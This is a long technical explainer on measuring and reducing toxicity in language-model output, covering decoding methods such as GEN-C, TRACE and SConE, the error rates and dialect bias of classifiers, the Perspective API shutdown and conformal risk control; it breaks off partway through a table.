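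Most experiments on reducing toxicity use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of almost 100,000 text openings that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. A model continues each opening several times, often 25, and a classifier scores the continuations. Researchers then report two measures:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among the continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
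- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, usually one that scores .5 or more.

For example, suppose the continuations of one prompt score .1, .2 and .7, and those of another score .1, .1 and .3. The expected maximum toxicity is (.7 + .3) / 2 = .5. The toxicity probability is 50%, although only one of the six continuations is toxic.

The second measure therefore depends heavily on the number of continuations. If each one has an independent 1% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is 5% with five continuations per prompt, 10% with ten and 22% with 25. Results from papers that use different numbers of continuations aren't directly comparable.

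A model can avoid toxicity by writing nonsense, so researchers also report perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to another, usually larger, language model. A perplexity of 20 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is usually better, but repetitive text also has a low perplexity.

### Banning a list of toxic expressions

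Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, tested how far a word list can reduce toxicity. They banned a public list of swear words, slurs and other profanity. Their method, GEN-C, corrects complete drafts:

1. The model writes a draft without any restriction.
2. For each position in the draft, the program calculates how likely every token in the vocabulary would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same.
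3. The program treats the positions as independent, which gives a simple distribution over texts similar to the draft. It excludes all texts with a banned expression and draws one of the others.
4. It does this for several drafts and picks one of the corrected texts by importance sampling.

In a simplified example from Ahmed and colleagues, the verb in a sentence has a 40% chance of being "hate", 50% of being "love" and 10% of being "adore". Banning "hate" raises the chance of "love" to 83% (50/60) and of "adore" to 17%. The correction can also change words next to the banned one. In another example, a draft that says a man is full of [expletive] becomes "He's full time employed".

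The weights correct for the simplification in step 3. For a draft *d* and a corrected text *y*, the weight is

*w* = *a*(*y*) × *n*(*d* | *y*) / (*a*(*d*) × *n*ᵦ(*y* | *d*))

Here *n*(*d* | *y*) is the probability of *d* in the simple distribution around *y*, and *n*ᵦ(*y* | *d*) is the probability of *y* in the distribution around *d* after the exclusion. A corrected text gets a high weight if the base model is likely to write it but the method rarely proposes it.

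Ahmed and colleagues prove that GEN-C never returns a text that violates the constraint. The exclusion in step 3 is exact, and the weights only affect which of the remaining texts is returned. The program also checks the canonical tokenisation of each text, so it catches a banned expression even when the model splits it into unusual tokens.

They tested GEN-C on Llama 3 8B, with Perspective as the classifier:

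| | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | 38.30% | 7.60% | .43 | 14.45 |
| Ban by masking | 32.43% | 6.93% | .40 | 14.50 |
| Ban by GEN-C | 28.00% | 6.35% | .37 | 14.50 |

Even with a strict ban on the listed words, more than a quarter of the toxic prompts still led to a toxic continuation. Ahmed and colleagues report 5 continuations per prompt in one place and 25 in another, so the percentages are hard to compare with those in other papers.

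GEN-C reduced toxicity by almost twice as much as the mask did, although both banned the same words. Unlike the mask, GEN-C approximates the target distribution, so it less often produces openings that tend to lead to a banned word. Such openings probably lead to other insults too.

### Guided decoding

Guided decoding uses the classifier's opinion of the finished text to choose each token. If acceptability is 1 minus the toxicity score, the rule is

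*p*(*v* | text so far) ∝ *a*(*v* | text so far) × *r*(text so far, then *v*)

where *r* is the average acceptability of all the texts that the base model might end up with. This is the exact rule for the target distribution with a graded score in place of pass or fail.

Suppose a model is continuing the text "People like you are the reason I" and gives "love" a probability of .4 and "left" a probability of .6. Suppose also that the finished texts have an average acceptability of .95 if the next word is "love" and .10 if it is "left". Guided decoding multiplies each word's probability by its average acceptability, which gives .38 for "love" and .06 for "left". It then picks words in proportion to these products, so it picks "love" 86% of the time without needing a list of banned words that includes "left".

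This rule multiplies the probability of each finished text by its acceptability, so even a perfect estimate of *r* wouldn't make it strict. A text with a toxicity score of .95 becomes less likely, but the model can still produce it. If 10% of a model's texts score .95 and the rest score .05, exact guidance reduces the toxic share to 0.6%, whereas a strict filter reduces it to zero.

The main difficulty is estimating *r*, and three systems from 2021 train extra models to do it. FUDGE trains a classifier, as it does for keywords. GeDi uses a smaller language model that can write in a toxic or a non-toxic mode, and compares how likely each token is in the two modes. DExperts combines the base model with an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text, and favours tokens that are more likely under the expert than under the anti-expert.

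Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) argue in *TRACE Back from the Future* that such models are hard to train well because they have to predict, from only the beginning of a text, both how it will continue and how acceptable the result will be. A developer also has to train a new model for each attribute.

### TRACE

TRACE uses a hidden Markov model (HMM) to predict how the text will continue, as Ctrl-G does for keywords, and a separate, very simple classifier to score the predicted continuation for toxicity. The same HMM works with any number of classifiers.

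The classifier gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the acceptability of a text is the product of its tokens' weights:

acceptability(*y*) = *w*(*y*₁) × *w*(*y*₂) × … × *w*(*y*ₙ)

Because this is a product, the program can fill in a table backwards, as Ctrl-G does, and average exactly over all of the HMM's continuations.

Suppose that "idiot" has a weight of .1 and every other token a weight of 1. The HMM has a friendly state, in which it never writes "idiot", and a hostile state, in which it writes "idiot" half the time. The average weight of a token is then 1 in the friendly state and .5 × .1 + .5 × 1 = .55 in the hostile one. From the friendly state, the HMM moves to the hostile one with a probability of .1. From the hostile state, it stays there with a probability of .6. The expected product of the weights still to come is:

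| Tokens left | HMM now in the friendly state | HMM now in the hostile state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | .96 | .73 |
| 2 | .90 | .62 |

With one token left, the first figure is .9 × 1 + .1 × .55 = .955. With two left, each possible next state contributes its probability times its average weight times its entry in the row above.

Suppose that the language model is equally likely to write "We" or "You", with two more tokens to follow, and that the HMM is in the friendly state after "We" and the hostile state after "You". TRACE picks "You" with a probability of .62 / (.62 + .90), or 41%. The word "You" has a weight of 1, but TRACE lowers its probability from 50% because of the tokens that tend to follow it. The table depends only on the hidden state and the number of tokens left, so the program can reuse it for every prompt.

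To find the weights, Weng and colleagues collected toxicity scores from Perspective and fitted the product to the corresponding acceptability. They minimised the squared error between the logarithms, which heavily penalises overlooking toxic text. The penalty for predicting an acceptability of .5 is about 7.5 times as large when the correct value is .1 as when it is .9.

In effect, this classifier is a word list with grades. It ignores word order, so it gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same score. An insult made entirely of ordinary words can also score well. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers match Perspective's scores more closely. TRACE nevertheless did better than the systems with trained guides in their main test, on 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each. The base model was GPT-2 Large, and Perspective scored the output:

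| System | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | .385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| GeDi | .363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| FUDGE | .302 | 37.1% | 13.0 |
| DExperts | .314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| Training with DPO | .180 | 2.6% | 21.6 |
| TRACE | .187 | 2.6% | 27.5 |
| TRACE, sharpened | .163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |

The sharpened version pushes the estimates of *r* towards 0 or 1 before using them. For example, if it raises the odds to the power of 1.5, an estimate of .8 becomes .89 and one of .2 becomes .11. More sharpening reduces toxicity further but makes the text less fluent.

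DPO reduced toxicity about as much as TRACE, but its text was less varied. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from .87 to .76 with DPO but stayed at .87 with TRACE. On Google's Gemma-2B, TRACE reduced the probability of toxicity from 23% to 2%, while DPO reduced it to 6%.

TRACE also takes little computing once the HMM exists. Fitting the classifier took about ten seconds, while GeDi needed five hours of training. Generation took 1.1 times as long as usual, compared with two to three times for GeDi and DExperts. A later method by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, which uses the language model instead of the HMM to process the context, reached an expected maximum toxicity of .152 and a toxicity probability of 1.5% on GPT-2 Large, only slightly better than sharpened TRACE.

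The comparison with older systems is less reliable, because Weng and colleagues took most of those results from earlier papers and Jigsaw has changed Perspective over time. A system can therefore look less toxic simply because its developers tested it later. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

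*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) avoided this problem by rerunning the older systems with GPT-2 Large, using 1,199 particularly difficult prompts and three continuations for each. The toxicity probability was 63.9% without control, 56.2% with DExperts and 25.0% with GeDi, which reverses the order of the two systems in the table. The paper's much lower temperature, 0.1, may be part of the reason. Once Jigsaw shuts Perspective down, nobody will be able to repeat either comparison with the same classifier.

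TRACE also learned its weights from Perspective, so a low toxicity score from Perspective partly measures how well TRACE imitates that classifier. Weng and colleagues had a GPT-4 model rate the output as well. With TRACE, Gemma-2B's average rating for non-toxicity rose from 4.39 to 4.69, while its fluency rating hardly changed (3.76 and 3.72).

### SConE

SConE, the method in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, keeps the neural classifier and approximates the average instead. It uses the classifier's embedding of each token, which is a list of numbers, and the gradient of the classifier's score, which is how much the score would change if those numbers changed slightly.

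For each new token, SConE does the following:

1. It takes the base model's most likely next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, it quickly drafts the rest of the text with ModernBERT, a smaller model that fills in missing words. The draft starts out rough, and the program improves it by redrawing individual words to fit those around them.
3. It runs the classifier on the draft and calculates both the acceptability and its gradient.
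4. It considers all the texts that result from replacing words in the draft, treating the positions as independent, as GEN-C does. It calculates the average embedding of these texts.
5. It uses the gradient to estimate how acceptable these texts are on average.
6. It adjusts the candidate's probability according to this estimate.

The estimate in step 5 is

*r* ≈ *s*(draft) + gradient × (average embedding − draft's embedding)

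where *s* is the classifier's acceptability score. Suppose for simplicity that an embedding is a single number. The draft has an acceptability of .9 and an embedding of .2, the average embedding of similar texts is .5, and the gradient is −.8. The estimate is then .9 − .8 × .3 = .66. The draft itself is fine, but similar texts tend to be worse, so SConE makes the candidate less likely than the draft alone would suggest. It gets this information from a single run of the classifier, whereas ordinary sampling would need many drafts.

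The approximation works best for texts close to the draft, because a gradient describes only small changes. If the draft is a compliment but most other continuations are insults in different words, the estimate can be far too high. The method also needs more computation per token than TRACE. With ten candidates per token, a text of 25 tokens takes 250 drafts and 250 runs of the classifier.

The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B with 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. For each prompt, every method produced ten continuations of up to 25 tokens. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa trained to detect toxicity:

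| Method | Toxicity probability | On toxic prompts only | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 37.25% | 64.50% | .371 | 12.18 |
| Beam search | 17.25% | 31.50% | .182 | 8.00 |
| Best-of-*n* | 2.75% | 4.50% | .049 | 15.46 |
| SConE | 0.25% | 0.00% | .019 | 14.88 |

Beam search has the lowest perplexity because its text was repetitive. SConE produced less toxicity than best-of-*n* and slightly more fluent text.

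Plain sampling produced at least one toxic continuation for 149 of the 400 prompts, best-of-*n* for 11 and SConE for one. One failure in 400 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 1.2%. The same RoBERTa classifier guided and graded the text, so the figures don't show whether another classifier or a person would find it equally harmless.

All of these experiments used small models without the safety training that chatbots receive, so the models' toxicity without control is a poor guide to how often a current chatbot insults its users.

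### Low toxicity scores and strict filters

Keeping the average toxicity score low is a different goal from keeping every reply below a threshold. If 99 replies score .01 and one scores .95, the average is only about .02, but a filter with a threshold of .5 would block the last reply. If 100 replies all score .49, they all pass the filter, but the average is much higher, at .49.

TRACE and SConE lower toxicity scores but don't enforce a threshold. TRACE relies on an HMM's predictions and a simplified classifier, and even if both are accurate, toxic text usually still has a nonzero probability. SConE passes its estimates through a softmax, so it never reduces a candidate's probability to zero.

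Saglam and Kalogerias come closer to a filter with TIDE, which uses the classifier's score as a stopping rule. TIDE makes small random changes to the prompt's embeddings, measures how they affect the toxicity of the model's answer, and moves the embeddings in the direction that reduces toxicity. It stops when the answer scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds even if the answer is still toxic. On the 1,199 difficult prompts, TIDE reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 63.9% to 0.3%, or about four prompts, after an average of 3.17 rounds.

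Any of these methods would become strict if it checked its final output and abstained when the check failed. In SConE's experiment, best-of-*n* would then have returned nothing for the 11 prompts where it produced toxic text.

A filter can be strict without guidance. Under plain sampling, 149 prompts had between one and ten toxic continuations each, so at most 1,490 of the 4,000 continuations were toxic and at least 63% would have passed. But 129 of the 149 prompts came from the toxic half of the test, and a filter would need more drafts for these or abstain more often. Guidance can reduce the number of rejected drafts while introducing some distortion, as GUARD's trained proposal does.

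## What passing a toxicity classifier shows

A program that checks its final output can guarantee that every reply it publishes scored below the toxicity threshold. Developers usually want to conclude more than that, by an argument like this:

1. The reply passed the classifier.
2. The classifier tracks toxicity.
3. Therefore, the reply isn't toxic.

The program can make the first premise certain. The second premise is ambiguous. If it means that toxic texts never pass, the conclusion follows, but no existing classifier is that reliable. If it means that toxic texts tend to get higher scores, it is true of many classifiers but makes the conclusion only probable. That probability depends on the classifier's error rates and on how often the model writes something toxic.

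### How the errors add up

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, and that the filter errs on 1% of the toxic replies and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 replies:

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 99 | 99 | 198 |
| Published | 1 | 9,801 | 9,802 |

If a filter correctly classifies 99% of toxic replies and 99% of harmless ones, half of the replies it blocks will be harmless when harmless replies are 99 times as common as toxic ones. A service that generates 100,000 replies a day would block 990 toxic replies and 990 harmless ones, and publish 10 toxic replies.

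When a model produces fewer toxic replies, a larger share of the replies the filter blocks are harmless. If only 0.1% of replies are toxic, the same filter blocks about ten toxic replies and 100 harmless ones out of 10,000, so 91% of the blocked replies are harmless.

In general, let π be the share of replies that are toxic, *m* the share of toxic replies that the filter misses, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it blocks. The probability that a published reply is toxic is

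π*m* / (π*m* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*))

When π and *f* are small, this is close to π × *m*, so a reply that passes the filter is roughly *m* times as likely to be toxic as an unfiltered one. A filter that misses 1% of toxic replies reduces the risk to about a hundredth of its original level, but one that misses 70% reduces it only to about seven tenths.

These averages don't show what happens on the requests that matter most. Suppose a user sends a request for which 99% of the model's drafts are toxic. With the same error rates, the probability that a draft is toxic and passes is .99 × .01, which equals the probability that it is harmless and passes, .01 × .99. A program that keeps drawing until a draft passes will therefore give this user a toxic reply half the time. Limiting the number of drafts helps because only about 2% of them pass. With a limit of ten, the program abstains on 82% of such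 requests.

### Classifier scores and human judgement

Researchers measure a classifier's errors by comparing its scores with people's judgments of which texts are toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind made an early comparison of this kind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model in several ways, including removing documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, and generating up to four drafts and stopping at the first that a second classifier scored below .01.

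By Perspective's scores, 44% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25. Combining the strictest training filter with the filter on drafts reduced that share to 1%. At least three people then rated each continuation in a sample of 300 per method, which included extra ones from the high end of the scale.

The raters agreed that the methods worked, and methods with better Perspective scores generally got better human ratings too. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above .75 to be harmless. This is expected, because when a model rarely writes anything toxic, most of the texts a classifier flags are false positives.

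The false alarms also had a pattern. Of the outputs that scored above .5 from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% mentioned the word "gay". A filter with this fault makes a whole subject rarer, but that may not show up in the loss, the usual measure of a language model's quality, which is the average negative log probability per token of real text. Welbl and colleagues note that if a filter on drafts accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss on a text of *n* tokens by more than −log(ε)/*n*. If a filter blocks 99% of all texts about actresses, for example, the loss on a text of 100 tokens rises by at most log(100)/100, or 0.046, compared with the original model's loss of about 2.4.

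The raters often disagreed. Their agreement was about .49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An error rate of 1% therefore means little unless the developer also says who judged the texts and how many raters had to call a text toxic for it to count as toxic.

### African American English

The classifier can also pick up the raters' habits. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of .06, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing and is harmless in African American English, a score of .95.

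To find out how common such errors are, they trained classifiers on two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. They used another model to estimate from each tweet's words whether it was in African American English or in the English more typical of white Americans. The table shows how often a classifier wrongly applied the label to tweets in each group.

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
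| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 tweets | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The 46.3% doesn't predict the rate in everyday text, because the first collection started from a list of hate-speech terms and crowdworkers labelled 77% of its tweets offensive. The gap between the dialects is more informative, and part of it comes from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes", but this fell to 33.1% when workers were first told the likely dialect. A classifier that reproduces labels from workers who weren't told the dialect can look accurate and still treat the dialect as offensive.

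*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that an older open classifier gave tweets in African American English an average toxicity score of .279, compared with .148 for tweets in standard English. The two groups of tweets differ in content as well as dialect, but Ghimire assumed that all of them were harmless, so the averages don't show how much of the gap is due to bias and how much to content.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 translate each of 2,400 harmless and 2,216 toxic prompts for image generators into five dialects of English, keeping the content the same. They then ran text filters, including the small open classifier NSFW-T, on the originals and the translations.

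| | Harmless prompts blocked, standard English | Harmless prompts blocked, African American English | Toxic prompts caught, standard English | Toxic prompts caught, African American English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T blocked twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English. OpenAI's model did not block more harmless prompts in the dialect, but it caught slightly fewer of the toxic ones. It also missed 70% of the toxic prompts in standard English, so by the formula above, passing it would lower a 1% risk of toxicity only to about 0.7%. Some of these misses may reflect a difference in policy, because the labels came from a benchmark with its own 14 categories of harm.

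Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the results for NSFW-T. Random typos that changed the prompts about as much as the dialect did, by a numerical measure of similarity, barely changed the share of harmless prompts that NSFW-T blocked. The effect also depended on the dialect, with the rate rising to 43.8% for Chicano English, staying the same for Indian English and falling to 8.0% for Jamaican English.

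Adding a small amount of dialect text to the training data may fix this fault. When Kim, Choi and Kim retrained the same type of classifier on standard English alone, its false-positive rates for dialects and standard English differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training texts were in dialect, the difference was about 0.1 points. However, both the training and the test prompts were machine translations, and people who speak these dialects may write differently.

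### The same sentence about different groups

A classifier may also react to the mention of a group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tests this with HateCheck, a set of short English sentences with known answers. HateCheck tests for hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity because it has to attack people for belonging to a protected group. Each of its 421 templates, such as "I have so much disdain for these [group]", has seven versions that differ only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants.

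Four recent language models were instructed to classify each sentence in HateCheck and give a reason. All four averaged more than 95% accuracy across hateful and non-hateful sentences.

GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's non-hateful sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This difference may not show bias, because HateCheck doesn't contain the same kinds of sentence for every group. It includes reclaimed slurs only for some groups, and eight of the 13 sentences about Black people that the model wrongly flagged contained slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed.

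Wang and Song therefore compared versions of the same template. For each template, they took a group's error (1 or 0) and subtracted the average error for the other six groups. Averaged over the non-hateful templates, the error rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points higher than for the other groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Much of the apparent disparity came from the composition of the benchmark.

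Quoted hate speech caused another kind of false positive. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote a hateful statement to challenge it. The model failed to distinguish quoting a statement from endorsing it. These errors were spread evenly over the groups, so the model wasn't treating one group worse than another.

The differences in missed hate remained in this comparison. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it called that version personal or denied that it targeted a group, but described another version as an attack on a protected group. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced Hy4's gap for women only from 8.3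 to 6.7 points, which could be chance. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4 missed more hate against them after it was added.

This study qualifies the evidence about dialect, because comparing groups can mislead if their texts differ. It doesn't overturn that evidence, because it doesn't test dialect and one filter shows a gap on the translated prompts even though their content is the same. Whatever the benchmark's composition, a filter can still block someone for using a reclaimed slur among friends. The study is also limited in scope, since all four models come from Chinese companies and the template sentences are simpler than what people write online.

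Some of the "errors" were disagreements about definitions. All four models misclassified 26 sentences, and 24 of these were attacks on individuals or on groups that HateCheck doesn't treat as protected, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels this non-hateful, but a chatbot's developer would want a toxicity filter to block it.

### Harm without toxic words

Classifiers catch insults and slurs more easily than implicit hate speech, which expresses contempt without slurs. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and those of OpenAI and Amazon. All five missed too much implicit hate speech. One of their examples, which names no group, is the claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. The services also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and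 replies to hate speech.

Errors are also more common in some languages than in others. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested how well five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual classifiers, could tell harmful texts from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

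Sometimes the harm in a message depends on who sends it and to whom. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which may be about a surprise present if an older sister sends it to a 13-year-old, but may be an attempt to isolate the child if the sender is an adult stranger. A classifier given only the message has to score both cases the same.

A toxicity classifier doesn't check facts. A friendly story in which a child safely eats wild mushrooms would pass, and a children's app could publish it. A better toxicity classifier wouldn't help, because the story isn't toxic. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter outside the model can catch every harmful output for some language models and some kinds of harm.

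### The standard measure and its end

For almost a decade, researchers' main evidence that a language model's output wasn't toxic was a low score from Perspective. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017 and made it free. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, some of them for the comment sections of newspapers such as *The New York Times*. In their survey of 241 papers, Hartmann and colleagues sorted the research by how it used Perspective:

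| Use | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| As a classifier to test or compare with others | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the object of a critique | 18 |

Combining the second and fourth uses is risky. Suppose a developer removes every document that Perspective calls toxic, trains a model on the rest and then measures the model's toxicity with Perspective. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people, the training data will contain fewer of them and the model will write fewer. Its score then improves for a reason unrelated to toxicity, and measuring with the same classifier can't reveal the mistake.

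Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention, so a reply with an insult after that point could pass. It also gave one abusive Hindi word a score of .10 and the same insult in English .97.

Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier from time to time without version numbers or a public list of changes. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on HELM, a widely used public comparison of language models, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. HELM's maintainers had scored each model's output when they added the model, so they could have used different versions of Perspective for different models. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models.

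On HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of outputs that score as toxic, the results of 13 models changed. Because a model's rank also depends on the other models' results, 24 models changed places. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although its outputs were the same. HELM was only about six months old at the time. Most of the changes in score were small, and the least toxic models stayed near the top, so the old ranking was still of some use. But a developer choosing between two models in the middle of the list might have chosen differently a few months later.

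Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. It says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to check old results or compare a new classifier with Perspective, but after the shutdown nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for a new text.

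Hartmann and colleagues find no full replacement for Jigsaw's Perspective API. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version. Classifiers such as ShieldGemma, which read a written policy, can give different results when the policy is reworded.

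### When the classifier changes or disappears

A guarantee about a classifier's score always refers to a particular classifier. If *s*ᵥ(*y*) is the score that version *v* gives the text *y*, the constraint is

*b*ᵥ(*y*) = 1 when *s*ᵥ(*y*) < *t*

A reply that passed version 1 of a classifier will always have passed version 1, but once the provider installs version 2, the same program with the same threshold enforces a different constraint. The program is still strict, since it never returns a reply that fails the current version, but it may publish replies that it would have blocked the day before. For example, retraining Perspective changed about 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts from toxic to non-toxic, which would have made a filter that used Perspective more lenient without any change to the filter's code.

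An update also affects methods that learned from the old scores. The new version may reject more drafts from a proposal trained with GUARD. This takes more computing time, but the guarantee still holds if the program runs the new version on every draft. TRACE's word weights would keep steering the model towards text the old version accepted. Any earlier estimate of how often the filter makes mistakes would no longer apply.

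When a classifier is discontinued, the test can't run. A service that still relies on Perspective on 1 January 2027 will get no scores. Its program will have to either withhold every reply, which shuts down the service, or publish replies unchecked, which ends the guarantee.

Switching to another classifier with the same threshold doesn't restore the old guarantee, because a score of .5 can mean something different on the new classifier. While both classifiers are available, a developer can run them on the same sample of replies and have people judge the replies that the classifiers label differently. After that, it helps to rescore a fixed set of texts every week, because a change in the scores reveals an unannounced update.

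A developer who runs a saved copy of an open classifier avoids silent updates and a shutdown, so the constraint stays the same, like the children's word list. But language changes, and a classifier from 2026 won't recognise a slur invented in 2028, so the developer eventually has to choose between keeping the test the same and updating it.

### Why use an imperfect filter?

A filter can be worth using even if passing it doesn't show that a reply isn't toxic. In the first example, the filter reduced the number of toxic replies in 10,000 from 100 to one. Even a filter that missed 70% of them would remove 30. Welbl and colleagues found that every method they tested lowered average toxicity as judged by human raters, despite the false alarms.

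False alarms also matter less for a chatbot than on a social network, where wrongly blocking a post silences a person. A chatbot can usually generate another draft when one is wrongly blocked, and at the error rates in the first example it needs only 1.02 drafts per reply on average. This is a good reason to set a strict threshold for generated text.

The reply is weaker if the false alarms mostly affect stories about one subject. Suppose the classifier behind the reading app blocks nine out of ten stories about a girl with two fathers. A child who asks for such a story may get nothing, or only a story in which the fathers hardly appear. The filter would still have little effect on average, because few children ask for that story. A developer can find such problems by measuring the acceptance rate separately for different subjects and dialects.

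The benefit also needs measuring, by having people judge the service's own replies. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one published reply in 10,000 is toxic, they would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen replies and find no toxic ones.

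## Filters that hold with a stated probability

A developer can use human ratings to choose a filter's threshold as well as to count its errors. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then calculates the loosest threshold that is statistically guaranteed to stay within this limit.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced a general method for this in *Conformal Risk Control*. It needs a calibration set, here *n* prompts, each with a reply, the classifier's score for that reply and human raters' verdict on whether it is toxic. At a given threshold, a reply has a loss of 1 if the filter would publish it and the raters call it toxic, and 0 otherwise, so blocked replies always have a loss of 0.

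If *k* is the number of toxic replies that the filter would publish, the developer picks the loosest threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable risk. For example, with 100 rated replies and a limit of 5%, the calculation might look like this:

| Threshold | Replies published | Toxic replies published | (*k* + 1) / 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .2 | 60 | 0 | 0.99% |
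| .4 | 78 | 2 | 2.97% |
| .5 | 85 | 4 | 4.95% |
| .6 | 90 | 5 | 5.94% |
| .8 | 95 | 8 | 8.91% |

The developer picks .5 rather than .6 because the formula adds one to the number of toxic replies published, as if the next reply were certain to be toxic. At .6, exactly five of the 100 replies are toxic and published, which would meet the limit without that addition.

If the developer already knew the verdict on the next reply, they could pick the loosest threshold at which at most 5% of all 101 replies are toxic and published. If the replies are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 101, so the chance that it is toxic and published is at most 5%. In practice, the developer doesn't know the verdict and counts the next reply as toxic and published, which makes the threshold at least as strict. A stricter threshold never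 publishes more toxic replies, so the 5% limit still holds.

Under this formula, stricter limits require more ratings. Even if *k* is zero, 100 ratings can't support a limit below about 1%, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999. If no threshold meets the limit, the filter has to block everything.

The 5% is a share of all requests, not of published replies. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that accepts 10 of 100 answers, two of them wrong. Those two errors are 2% of all queries but 20% of accepted answers. A filter can therefore meet its limit by blocking many replies, even if much of what it publishes is toxic.

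### How much a filter has to withhold

A user who reads only published replies may care more about the second rate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates what it takes to control it. If a share μ of the unfiltered outputs is bad, and at most a share α of the published ones may be, the filter must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all outputs. With 20% toxic replies and a limit of 5%, this is 15.8%. Even a perfect classifier, which blocks only toxic replies, has to block 15.8 out of every 100 to leave 4.2 toxic ones among 84.2. Real classifiers also block harmless replies, so they have to withhold more.

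Before calibrating a filter, a developer can compare the model's average risk with the desired limit. Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. On the hardest set of questions, the models' average risk was 80%, and no method could certify a limit of even 20%. For data extraction in JSON, where the risk was about 3%, the methods met the limit without withholding any output.

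### Why bound the worst cases?

Toxicity ratings often lie on a scale, for example when a reply's rating is the share of raters who call it toxic. As with classifier scores, a low average can hide a few very bad replies. Here are two sets of 100 replies with the same mean:

| Ratings | Mean | 90th percentile | Average of the worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 replies rated .10 | .10 | .10 | .10 |
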